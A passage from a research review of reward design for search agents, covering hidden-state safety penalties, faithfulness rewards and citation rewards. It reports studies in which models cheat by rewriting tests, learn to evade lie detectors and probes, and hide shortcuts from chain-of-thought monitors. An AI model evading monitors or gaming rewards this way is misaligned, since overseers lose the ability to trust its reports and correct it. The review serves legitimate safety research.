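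Yang and colleagues scaled d to length 1. They took the hidden states from the starting model, at the marker that opens a search query. For Qwen, they compared the same harmful requests with and without making it search early, because otherwise it often refused and then searched for something harmless. Llama rarely searched after refusing, so they compared harmful requests with ordinary ones and made it search early both times. This step needs 600 harmful examples, but only once, before training begins.

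To test whether the direction affects queries, the researchers added twice its value to the starting models' hidden states as the models ran. Query safety rose from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama, and the models added phrases such as "legal consequences" to their queries. By the definition above, adding the direction should make queries more harmful, so the steering results presumably use the opposite sign. A direction associated with refusal raised Qwen's score slightly more, to 66.5, but by making the model enter a refusal as its search query.

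### Turning the direction into a penalty

During training, the agent attempts an ordinary question and a program scores its answer. The program then cuts the text off at the marker that opens the query and passes it through a frozen copy of the starting model. It takes the hidden state at that marker from one layer (layer 14 in Qwen, layer 20 in Llama), scales it to length 1 and multiplies it with d, number by number, adding up the results. This sum is the projection. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if the hidden state leans towards the harmful side. The reward is

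r = r_task − λ · max(0, projection)

Because of the maximum, a harmless query receives neither a penalty nor a bonus. Yang and colleagues set λ to 16, so a projection of 0.04 produces a penalty of 0.64, which reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.36. For any projection above 0.0625, the penalty exceeds the reward for a correct answer.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. Two are correct, and one of these has a projection of 0.04. The other three attempts receive no penalty. The rewards are 1, 0.36, 0 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are about +1.62, +0.05, −0.83 and −0.83. Training therefore strongly encourages the correct attempt without a penalty and barely encourages the penalised one. Unlike SafeSearch's small query score, this penalty can outweigh the score for the answer.

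The frozen copy keeps the measure fixed while the agent changes. But language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the opening marker reflects only the question, the agent's reasoning and anything it has already retrieved, not the query that follows. Two runs that are identical up to that point get the same penalty, even if one then produces a harmless query and the other a dangerous one. SafeSearch's judge, which evaluates the query itself, could distinguish the two.

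### How well the penalty works

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on the 7B Qwen and 3B Llama models, using GRPO for 200 steps. With early search, the trained Qwen agent's queries scored 39.7, against 37.0 for its starting model, and Llama's scored 24.8 against 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, and computing the penalty added 0.3% to the GPU work in each step. The researchers accurately describe this as restoring the starting models' safety, but those models were already unsafe with early search. The penalty prevents most of the harm that search training would add, but does little to reduce the harm the starting models already produced.

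Surprisingly, ordinary questions provide enough signal, because the direction measures a tendency that harmless text can also show to a small degree. About 9.7% of Qwen's training queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. A history question about how an assassin obtained a weapon might, for instance. After training without the penalty, the agents' hidden states were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful side as those of the starting models. Penalising even small projections may therefore counter this drift before a harmful request appears.

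It is less clear how the training carries over to harmful requests. In training, the agent can lower its penalty by changing the reasoning it writes before a query. In the test, it often has to search before writing any reasoning, so the improvement must come from a more general change in the model. That change seems to happen quickly, since fewer than 1% of queries triggered the penalty by step 50 of Qwen's training.

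Adding 8,000 harmful examples to the benign data worked about as well as using benign data alone. Training only on harmful examples, with the penalty and no reward for answers, destroyed the agent's ability to search, because nothing in the reward favoured useful searches. The agent either stopped searching or sent the literal word "query" to the search engine.

The researchers also tried a random direction, which did not improve safety. But none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection on it, so the penalty never applied and the run amounted to training without one. Reversing the direction would have penalised almost every query. A fairer control would use an unrelated direction that triggers the penalty about as often as the real one. The choice of a single layer also needs more testing, and Yang and colleagues suggest averaging the penalty over several layers.

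### Related rewards from hidden states

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a similar penalty to stop models from cheating on programming tasks. The models could earn full reward by rewriting the tests that checked their code. Wu and Tang computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They then penalised attempts that scored above their group's average on this direction.

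Without the penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of test attempts. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as Yang and colleagues do, reduced this to 64.8%, while reducing the reward proportionally lowered it to 24.9%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same two methods reduced the rate from 78.9% to 47.8% and 15.1%, respectively. A penalty from an LLM judge gave 31.6% and 23.6%, so the internal signal reduced cheating more than the judge only when the penalty was proportional. Proportional penalties take most from the attempts with the highest rewards, which here were the successful cheats. They might work differently for search agents, whose most accurate runs are usually harmless.

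A designer can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's hidden states. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims with web search, and the researchers trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to predict Gemini's judgements. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections.

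The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the later text more accurate, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Yang and colleagues' method is simpler because it needs no probe training and reads only one position in the text. Probes can learn finer distinctions, such as whether a correction replaces a false claim with a true one, but they need labelled examples to do so.

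### The risk of teaching evasion

Training against an internal detector may teach a model to avoid detection without behaving any better. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in 2022, in a passage quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The same worry applies to penalties on a model's written reasoning. If a model learns to evade the detector, developers also lose a tool they could have used to check the finished model.

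With a frozen copy, the agent cannot lower its penalty by changing its own hidden states, because the program never reads them. It can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misjudges.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that models can learn to evade a detector used in their training. Their lie detector read the original model's hidden states and helped to label examples for a reward model. The reward was 1 for a true answer, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers and almost always escaped detection. Detectors that caught over 90% led to mostly honest models, and so did a strong KL penalty, even with a weaker detector. This reward, however, favoured undetected lies over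 true answers. A search agent that answers ordinary questions gains nothing from the harmfulness of its queries, only from the habit of copying the question, so it probably has less reason to evade the penalty.

Accurate detectors do not always prevent reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to evade highly accurate probes and LLM judges on coding tasks. Monitors that gave the model more information suppressed reward hacking better, but the model also evaded them more often. Monitors built using these lessons reduced the rate of reward hacking in medical chat and biography writing from 70–100% to zero.

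Other experiments found little evasion. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes selected good corrections equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen one. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer responses that a probe rated less toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and a new probe trained afterwards still ranked a toxic response above a harmless one about 93% of the time. When the model was trained with an ordinary text classifier instead, that figure was only 77%. These results come from one noisy run per method. Gupta and Jenner (2025), cited by Wehner and Fritz, found that models can learn to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, while more complex probes resist better. The penalty on harmful queries uses a single linear direction, so its detector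 may be among the easier ones to evade.

Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to think that their agents did not simply evade the penalty, because a judge that had no part in the penalty scored the final queries by reading their text. But they tested the agents only on one-sentence requests, and with the same kind of early search they had used to find the problem. It is still unknown whether the penalty would withstand attacks designed to get around it. Wu and Tang found that their shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training or when a model learned to cheat, but they made that comparison on models trained without the penalty. A useful check for search agents would be to compute a new direction after training with the penalty and see whether it still separates harmful queries from harmless ones.

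## Rewarding reasoning that follows the retrieved evidence

Safety rewards affect what an agent searches for and what it tells the user. To check an answer, a user also needs to see how the agent got from the pages it read to its conclusion. Rewarding correct answers does nothing to ensure that the reasoning an agent writes between searches follows from those pages, even if that reasoning seems to show how the agent reached its conclusion.

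### Why a correct answer can ignore the evidence

Language models can answer many questions from what they learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much search agents depend on this knowledge, using BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that are supposed to require long web searches. Without any search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper also tested six models with a search engine whose collection contained no document supporting the right answer. Average success was 26.1% without search and 6.2% with this search engine. All six models did worse with it because searching drew them away from correct answers they could already give.

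More than half of the agents' queries started from something that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the agents used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. They often seem to guess an answer and then search for confirmation.

Exact match gives an agent the same score whether it reads "McComb, Mississippi" in a passage or remembers it, so training can also reinforce reasoning in which the agent misreads the passages or never mentions them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reasoning that only imitates deriving an answer from evidence can earn the same reward as reasoning that does derive it.

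### The three checks in VERITAS

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, propose a training method called VERITAS, which rewards a search agent for faithful reasoning as well as correct answers. They divide faithfulness into three checks, each of which compares two parts of a trajectory:

- **Reasoning to query:** the query follows from a need for information in the reasoning just before it.
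- **Evidence to reasoning:** the reasoning after a set of passages uses them, does not contradict them and makes no unsupported claims.
- **Reasoning to answer:** the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

Suppose an agent is asked where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. It writes that it must find out whose fragrance this is and searches for "Curious fragrance". The retrieved passage names Britney Spears but not her birthplace. The agent then writes that Curious is by Britney Spears, who was born in McComb, Mississippi, and gives that birthplace as its answer. The query passes its check because the agent searched for what it said it needed. The reasoning after the passage fails because nothing retrieved supports the birthplace. The answer passes because it matches the reasoning, and it also gets full marks on exact match.

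Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade existing agents on the first two checks. For the third, a program tests whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. This takes little compute, but it fails answers that rephrase the reasoning or follow from it by a simple inference.

Existing agents usually wrote queries that followed from their reasoning, but their reasoning followed less often from the evidence they retrieved. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent passed the query check 93.5% of the time and the evidence check 68.5% of the time. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, it passed the evidence check 56.4% of the time. Another agent, DeSA-7B, was almost as accurate as Search-R1 on Natural Questions (0.468 against 0.480) but passed the evidence check only 25.5% of the time,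 so an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its written reasoning uses what it found.

### The reward and its schedule

The full VERITAS reward is a weighted sum:

R = 1.0 · EM + 0.05 · (evidence to reasoning) + 0.02 · (reasoning to answer)

The reasoning-to-query check has a weight of 0 because the agents already passed it often and dropping it simplified training. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the run in the example earns 1.02. The agent would have earned 1.07 if it had searched for the birthplace and read it in a passage. A wrong answer with flawless reasoning earns 0.07, so faithfulness can separate two correct runs but can't make up for a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues trained with PPO, and accuracy dropped when they raised the weights above 0.05. Under GRPO, such small terms can have a much larger effect, as in the SafeSearch example.

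Claude was too slow and expensive to grade every step of training, so the researchers trained a reward model to imitate it. They had an earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's trajectories, and used 24,000 of these to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the evidence-to-reasoning check. On the remaining 3,000, the reward model agreed with Claude 89.9% of the time. It also matched 91% of the labels that one of the researchers gave to 100 examples by hand, while Claude matched 85%, but this sample is too small to establish that the reward model is better than Claude.

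In early experiments, using the faithfulness terms from the start made the agent slightly less accurate than Search-R1. Zhou and colleagues suspected that it was settling on safe, well-supported reasoning before it had explored different ways to search. They therefore rewarded only correctness for the first pass through the data, raised the faithfulness weights gradually over the next half pass, and kept them at full strength from then on.

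### Results, and a warning from the format reward

The table gives averages over seven question-answering datasets. All the agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward used in training | Exact match | Evidence to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Correctness and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Correctness and evidence to reasoning | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
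| The same, without the schedule | 0.433 | 0.766 | not given |
| Correctness and both faithfulness terms | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The evidence-to-reasoning term produced almost all of the improvement, and adding the other term changed little. The gain in accuracy is small but probably real, since three further training runs scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The gain in faithfulness varied widely between datasets. Faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions require combining several articles and users would find the agent's work hardest to check.

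Without the schedule, faithfulness on 2WikiMultiHopQA reached 0.595. Zhou and colleagues think the unscheduled agent learned to exploit the faithfulness reward, and their reason is that it was less accurate than the scheduled one. But its average accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's. If its faithfulness score is genuine, a developer who cares most about traceable reasoning might prefer the unscheduled agent.

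We can't tell from this experiment whether the score is genuine, because the reward model that graded the agents in training also produced the evidence-to-reasoning scores in the table. The 100 human labels don't help much, since they cover trajectories from before VERITAS training. The reward model also seems to become less reliable when an agent's writing changes. On Natural Questions, its grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 88% of the examples from ordinary Search-R1, but on only 73% of those from the agent trained with a format reward, which it graded too generously. Regrading the VERITAS agents with an independent judge, as Zhan and colleagues did for SafeSearch, would show how much of the improvement remains.

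The format reward, a common addition, raised exact match slightly, but faithfulness fell from 0.608 to 0.363. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have counted this as an improvement. Zhou and colleagues read the trajectories and found that the agent often went straight from the retrieved passages to its next query without discussing what it had read. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer, so the answer seldom appeared in its reasoning. They examined only one agent of this kind.

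### Reasoning that looks supported and reasoning that produced the answer

The format-trained agent probably used the passages, even though it didn't write about them. It averaged 0.436, while a similar model trained without a search engine averaged 0.276, and the difference must come largely from what the agent retrieved. So its reasoning was a poor record of how it reached its answers. Conversely, an agent could remember that Britney Spears was born in McComb, search for her birthplace anyway, summarise the passage accurately and answer. It would pass all three VERITAS checks, even if it would have given the same answer whatever the passage contained.

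Transparency can therefore mean that the reasoning reads as supported, or that the reasoning actually produced the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the second meaning precise. For a prompt P, reasoning C and answer A, they require three things:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
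- **Completeness:** given the reasoning, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The reasoning-to-answer check in VERITAS is a simple test of sufficiency. The evidence-to-reasoning check tests whether the reasoning agrees with outside sources, which Jia and colleagues leave out. Neither check tests necessity, and no grader could establish it from a transcript alone, because that requires altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. VERITAS thus measures transparency in the first sense. This is still useful because a reader can use well-supported reasoning to verify an answer, whatever caused the agent to give it. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do when its memory and its sources disagree.

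Researchers can test the second sense by changing the evidence. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) alters what a Wikipedia search agent retrieves and leaves its reasoning alone. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to examine parts of chest X-rays before making a diagnosis. When they hid the parts it had chosen to rely on, its Brier score, which measures the error in its probability estimates, worsened by 0.029, so the evidence had a small effect on the diagnoses. A similar test for VERITAS, which Zhou and colleagues didn't run, would replace "McComb" in the passage with another town and count how often the agent still answered "McComb" while crediting the passage.

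Jia and colleagues also tried to train for the second kind of transparency without changing the reward. In one version, they blocked the part of each update that would strengthen direct links from the prompt to the answer, to encourage the model to work through its reasoning. They tested several such methods on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, and shortcuts became easier to see in the models' reasoning. In a search agent, retrieved passages sit between the pieces of reasoning, so a designer would have to decide whether the answer may draw on them directly.

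### The case against grading written reasoning

Many AI safety researchers think developers shouldn't grade a model's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought (CoT), at all. Developers read this reasoning to catch models that cheat or plan something harmful, which works only as long as the models write such things down. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, is the best-known source of this worry. It found that a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning could keep misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detected.

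An accident at Google had a similar result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

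This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Taken literally, that policy would rule out rewards from a monitor as well as penalties.

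Yet reasoning can become uninformative even when it isn't graded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. And if such reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that a faulty reward for the output can make a model's reasoning a poor guide to its behaviour. In one task, they asked models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length, while their reasoning still discussed how to stay within the limit. Across three such tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs in which the model exploited the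 faulty reward. Exact match is also a faulty reward if the developer wants answers based on evidence, because it gives the same reward for answers from memory. When Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the reward favoured and added that description to the prompt during training, the models discussed it openly.

### Whether rewarding support carries the same risk

VERITAS rewards supported reasoning, whereas Google accidentally penalised admissions. Because training compares each run with an expected score, a bonus of 0.05 for supported reasoning has much the same effect as a deduction of 0.05 for unsupported reasoning. It matters more which honest statements lose reward, and VERITAS discourages the agent from saying that it relied on memory. If the agent wrote "I remember that she was born in McComb", it would be telling the truth about its source, but the claim would fail the evidence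 check. It would earn more by implying that the birthplace came from the passage, provided the reward model didn't notice.

There are also reasons to expect less concealment than at Google. The agent can earn the bonus honestly by searching again and reporting what it finds, usually without losing accuracy, whereas Google's model could avoid the penalty honestly only by giving up shortcuts that helped it score well. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning can become less revealing when the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. This suggests that the risk for VERITAS is greatest when the agent can answer a question but can't find a page that supports the answer.

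Direct evidence is scarce. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) warns that both rewarding and penalising trustworthy-looking reasoning can lead to concealment, but it relies on OpenAI's experiments with training against a monitor, which are closer to Google's case. The nearest test of a positive reward comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output, and no judge grades how it reads. For each question x, the program samples n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and pair i earns

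r_i = (1 / |o_i|) · [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term in the brackets measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second how likely it is on average after the reasoning from all n attempts. Suppose the output is a single token with a probability of 0.9 after two of four pieces of reasoning, including its own, and 0.1 after the other two. The average is 0.5, and the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after all four, the reward would be 0, because the reasoning made no difference.

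A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code in which particular phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training may change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The new training reduced the share of attempts in which the model cheated from 86.3% to 26.6%. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before this training and 37.4% afterwards, when it wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other solutions. With training that left out the limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions.

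So a positive reward on reasoning can make it more revealing, at least when the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning looks to a judge. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reward models directly for a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains. An agent that remembers McComb and would answer the same way after any reasoning would earn nothing under their own reward, but VERITAS would give it full marks for a neat summary of the passage. Unlike VERITAS, however, their reward can't detect reasoning that misreports a source. They also didn't test search agents, whose attempts at one question differ in the passages they retrieve as well as in their reasoning. A designer would have to decide whether to swap the passages between attempts along with the reasoning or keep them fixed.

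## Rewarding sound citations and admitted uncertainty

VERITAS rewards the reasoning between searches, which most users never read. Users see the final answer and its citations, and need to know whether the cited pages support the answer and how much to trust it. Some researchers therefore reward agents for sound citations, and others for admitting uncertainty.

### Checking an answer fact by fact

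Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, propose a citation-aware rubric reward, or CaRR. It relies on the artificial questions that developers use to train agents for long searches, which string together several clues about unnamed people, places or things. Suppose the question is: "Which town, named after a railroad executive involved in the Crédit Mobilier scandal, was the birthplace of the singer who launched the fragrance Curious and released her first album in 1999?" Before training starts, a language model splits such a question into single facts, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find:

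1. Singer X launched Curious.
2. Singer X released her first album in 1999.
3. Singer X was born in town Y.
4. Town Y is named after executive Z.
5. Executive Z was involved in the Crédit Mobilier scandal.

These facts are the rubric, which stays the same throughout training. After each attempt by the agent, an LLM judge and a program go through three steps.

The judge first looks for the names of X, Y and Z in the final response. A fact counts only if the response names everyone and everything in it. An agent that answers only "McComb, Mississippi" gets no credit for any of the five facts, because each involves the singer or the executive. This step discourages agents from solving one or two clues and ignoring the rest.

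The program then collects the web addresses that the response cites and all the text the agent saw from those pages during its run. The judge checks each fact against this text, so an agent gains nothing by inventing names or citing pages it never saw. But the judge reads all the cited text together, so an agent could raise its score by citing every page it came across. To prevent this, the program accepts at most 20 cited pages. Even with this cap, a sentence can cite the wrong page and still pass if another cited page supports it.

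The last step keeps only facts connected to the final answer through other supported facts. Christina Aguilera also released her first album in 1999, so an agent that mistook her for the singer could find a page to support fact 2. But she was not born in McComb, so nothing links her to the answer, and the fact does not count. An agent that correctly names Britney Spears but cites no page for her birthplace also loses credit. Fact 3 fails, which cuts facts 1 and 2 off from McComb. Only facts 4 and 5 count, so the agent scores two out of five.

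The full reward combines this score with correctness:

R = 0.7 · C + 0.3 · C · (F / F_best)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, F is the share of facts that pass all three steps, and F_best is the highest share in the group of attempts at the same question. If the best attempt links all five facts, a correct answer with five linked facts earns 1.0, and a correct answer with two earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. A wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent cites its sources. Because F is compared with F_best, a correct answer with two linked facts would earn the full 1.0 if no attempt in the group had linked more.

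Zhang, Lv and colleagues call GRPO with this reward C-GRPO. If four attempts earn 1.0, 0.82, 0 and 0, their advantages are about +1.19, +0.79, −0.99 and −0.99, so training still encourages the poorly cited answer that earned 0.82. If all four answers are correct and earn 1.0, 1.0, 0.82 and 0.82, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Citations therefore matter most on questions the agent can already answer reliably, where a reward for correctness alone provides no signal.

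### What citation rewards achieved

To compare the two rewards, Zhang, Lv and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 832 example searches, then trained it on 2,234 artificial questions, once with the correctness reward alone and once with CaRR. They limited each run to 64,000 tokens during training and tested the agents on BrowseComp with both that limit and double that limit.

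| Training | BrowseComp accuracy, 64k tokens | BrowseComp accuracy, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Example searches only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Then correctness reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then CaRR | 17.9% | 24.8% |

The table compares training methods and shows little about how well search agents can do on BrowseComp, where OpenAI's o3 had already scored 49.7%. Correctness-only training helped at the length used in training but did slight harm when the agent had more room. Zhang, Lv and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. During training, the correctness-only agent made fewer and fewer tool calls, and it often answered from the last few clues without checking the others. The CaRR agent's tool calls fell at first and then kept rising.

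The researchers also counted linked facts on BrowseComp questions that all three agents had answered correctly. These questions contained 10.1 facts on average. The CaRR agent linked 5.2 of them, the agent without reinforcement learning 4.5 and the correctness-only agent 4.0. Even with the CaRR agent, then, a user could trace only about half of the facts behind a correct answer. That agent cited 4.3 pages per answer, far fewer than the cap allows.

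Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model measured how much each part of the reward contributes. With 128k tokens, accuracy on BrowseComp was 17.5% with the full reward, 16.5% without the check for names and 15.1% without the check for links. Without the link check, the agent could collect facts that had nothing to do with its answer. When wrong answers could also earn credit for citations, accuracy fell to 13.3%, below the 14.7% of the agent rewarded only for correctness. In groups with few correct answers, some well-cited wrong answers had received positive advantages. Differences of a point or two may be noise, though, since a weight of 0.1 for the citation score gave lower accuracy (13.0%) than no citation score.

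CaRR needs questions that split neatly into facts, and requests for research reports seldom do. *DR Tulu* (2025) instead extracts the claims from a finished report. A judge gives each cited claim 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does, so the agent can't improve its score by leaving out difficult citations. The reward also includes a precision score and the share of citations that point to something the agent retrieved.

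Both rewards score the finished answer, and GRPO then gives every step the same credit. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces each supported citation back to the step that first brought up the page and gives that step a larger share of the advantage, without changing the ranking of the attempts. It beat ordinary GRPO by 2.0 points on BrowseComp and by 5.5 on its Chinese counterpart, and it also works with a citation rubric.

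### Withholding credit for unsupported claims

With CaRR, an agent still earns at least 0.7 for a correct answer with invented support. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, consider this too generous for medicine. They describe an agent that correctly recommends a heart drug but claims the drug reduces cardiovascular events by 38%, when the cited trial found 14%. A doctor who believed the figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments.

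Their reward therefore has a gate, which gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the agent's evidence summary passes a check. A small model estimates how likely it is that each cited passage supports the claim, and the claim's score is that of its best passage. The reward is

R = C · G + 0.5 · F + 0.2 · V − 0.1 · min(T/8, 1)

If every claim scores above 0.7, G is 1 and F is the average score. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, G is 0 and F is −0.5. V is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and T is the number of searches.

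Suppose an agent makes three relevant searches. A correct answer with an average support of 0.9 earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 1.61. If a single claim fails the check, the same answer earns 0 − 0.25 + 0.2 − 0.04 = −0.09. A wrong answer with well-supported claims earns 0.61. CaRR would rank the correct answer with the failed claim above the wrong one, since it gives nothing for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' ranking makes sense if an invented justification is more dangerous than a mistake that a doctor can find by checking the sources.

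The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions using clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. The table gives accuracy, the share of claims without a supporting citation, and the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced the retrieved text with text about other questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Loss of accuracy with irrelevant text |
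|---|---|---|---|
| Example searches only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 8.4 |
| Then correctness reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 5.2 |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 16.6 |

Training for correctness alone raised accuracy but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Based on the last column, a likely reason is that the agent relied less on what it had retrieved and more on its memory. The agent trained with the full reward relied much more on its retrieved evidence. This is some evidence that rewarding answers for appearing supported can also make an agent use its sources.

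GPT-5.5, which played no part in the reward, graded these tests and agreed with physicians on 91.3% of a sample of 300 claims. Removing the gate but keeping the rest of the faithfulness reward raised the share of unsupported claims to 12.8%. The full reward also improved the safety score on a set of open-ended health consultations from 51.3 to 64.5, while correctness training left it almost unchanged.

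This reward also encourages over-citing. A claim's score comes from its best passage, so extra citations can raise the score but never lower it. Chen and colleagues expected the agent to retrieve heavily and cite many passages for each claim so that one might pass. To prevent this, they added the reward's last term, a small penalty for each search. Removing it raised the share of unsupported claims only slightly, from 4.7% to 5.8%. The term doesn't penalize citations, so an agent could still attach every passage it has already retrieved to every claim. CaRR limits citations directly, but an agent can use all 20 without penalty. A designer could instead deduct a little for each citation that adds no support.

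### Copied, conflicting and unreliable sources

A cited page can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. The page may be unreliable or copy another cited page, or the agent may have omitted contrary evidence it had read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can overlook missing caveats, and CaRR doesn't check for contrary evidence.

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All of the answers had already passed a check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the cited pages did not trace back to at least two independent origins, so their apparent agreement was repetition. Another 12.5% did not mention a conflict among the retrieved pages. Only 33.2% passed every check.

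The researchers turned these checks into a reward. A grader goes through six questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page that exists?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute the disagreement to the right sources or, if there is none, avoid claiming more or less than the pages support?
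6. If there is a disagreement, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, date and consistency?

The label is the number of the failed question, or 7 if the answer passes every question, and the reward is (label − 1)/6. An answer that cites three copies of one press release fails the third question and earns 0.33. An answer that cites independent pages but ignores a conflicting one fails the fourth and earns 0.5.

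Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to do this grading, and it correctly labeled 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. They then used it as the only reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote answers from a fixed set of search results. On 512 test questions, the average label from an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers that passed the first four grading questions rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, but only 9.8% passed all the grading questions.

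The experiment shows that a reward can improve how a model presents the evidence it is given. The model couldn't search, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to look for better evidence. The reward also didn't include correctness, so an agent could earn full marks for carefully presenting a wrong conclusion. The grader assesses the authority of sources only when they disagree. If two independent but unreliable websites make the same false claim and no retrieved page contradicts them, an answer that cites both can pass every question.

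In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested what happens when many pages repeat one false claim. For 1,114 questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, they added up to eight paraphrases of a short passage stating a wrong answer, while keeping the article with the right answer available. Eight paraphrases of the false claim changed 58–73% of the answers that agents had previously got right. Eight paraphrases of the true claim, worded in the same way, raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, so the agents were responding to repetition whether or not the claim was true.

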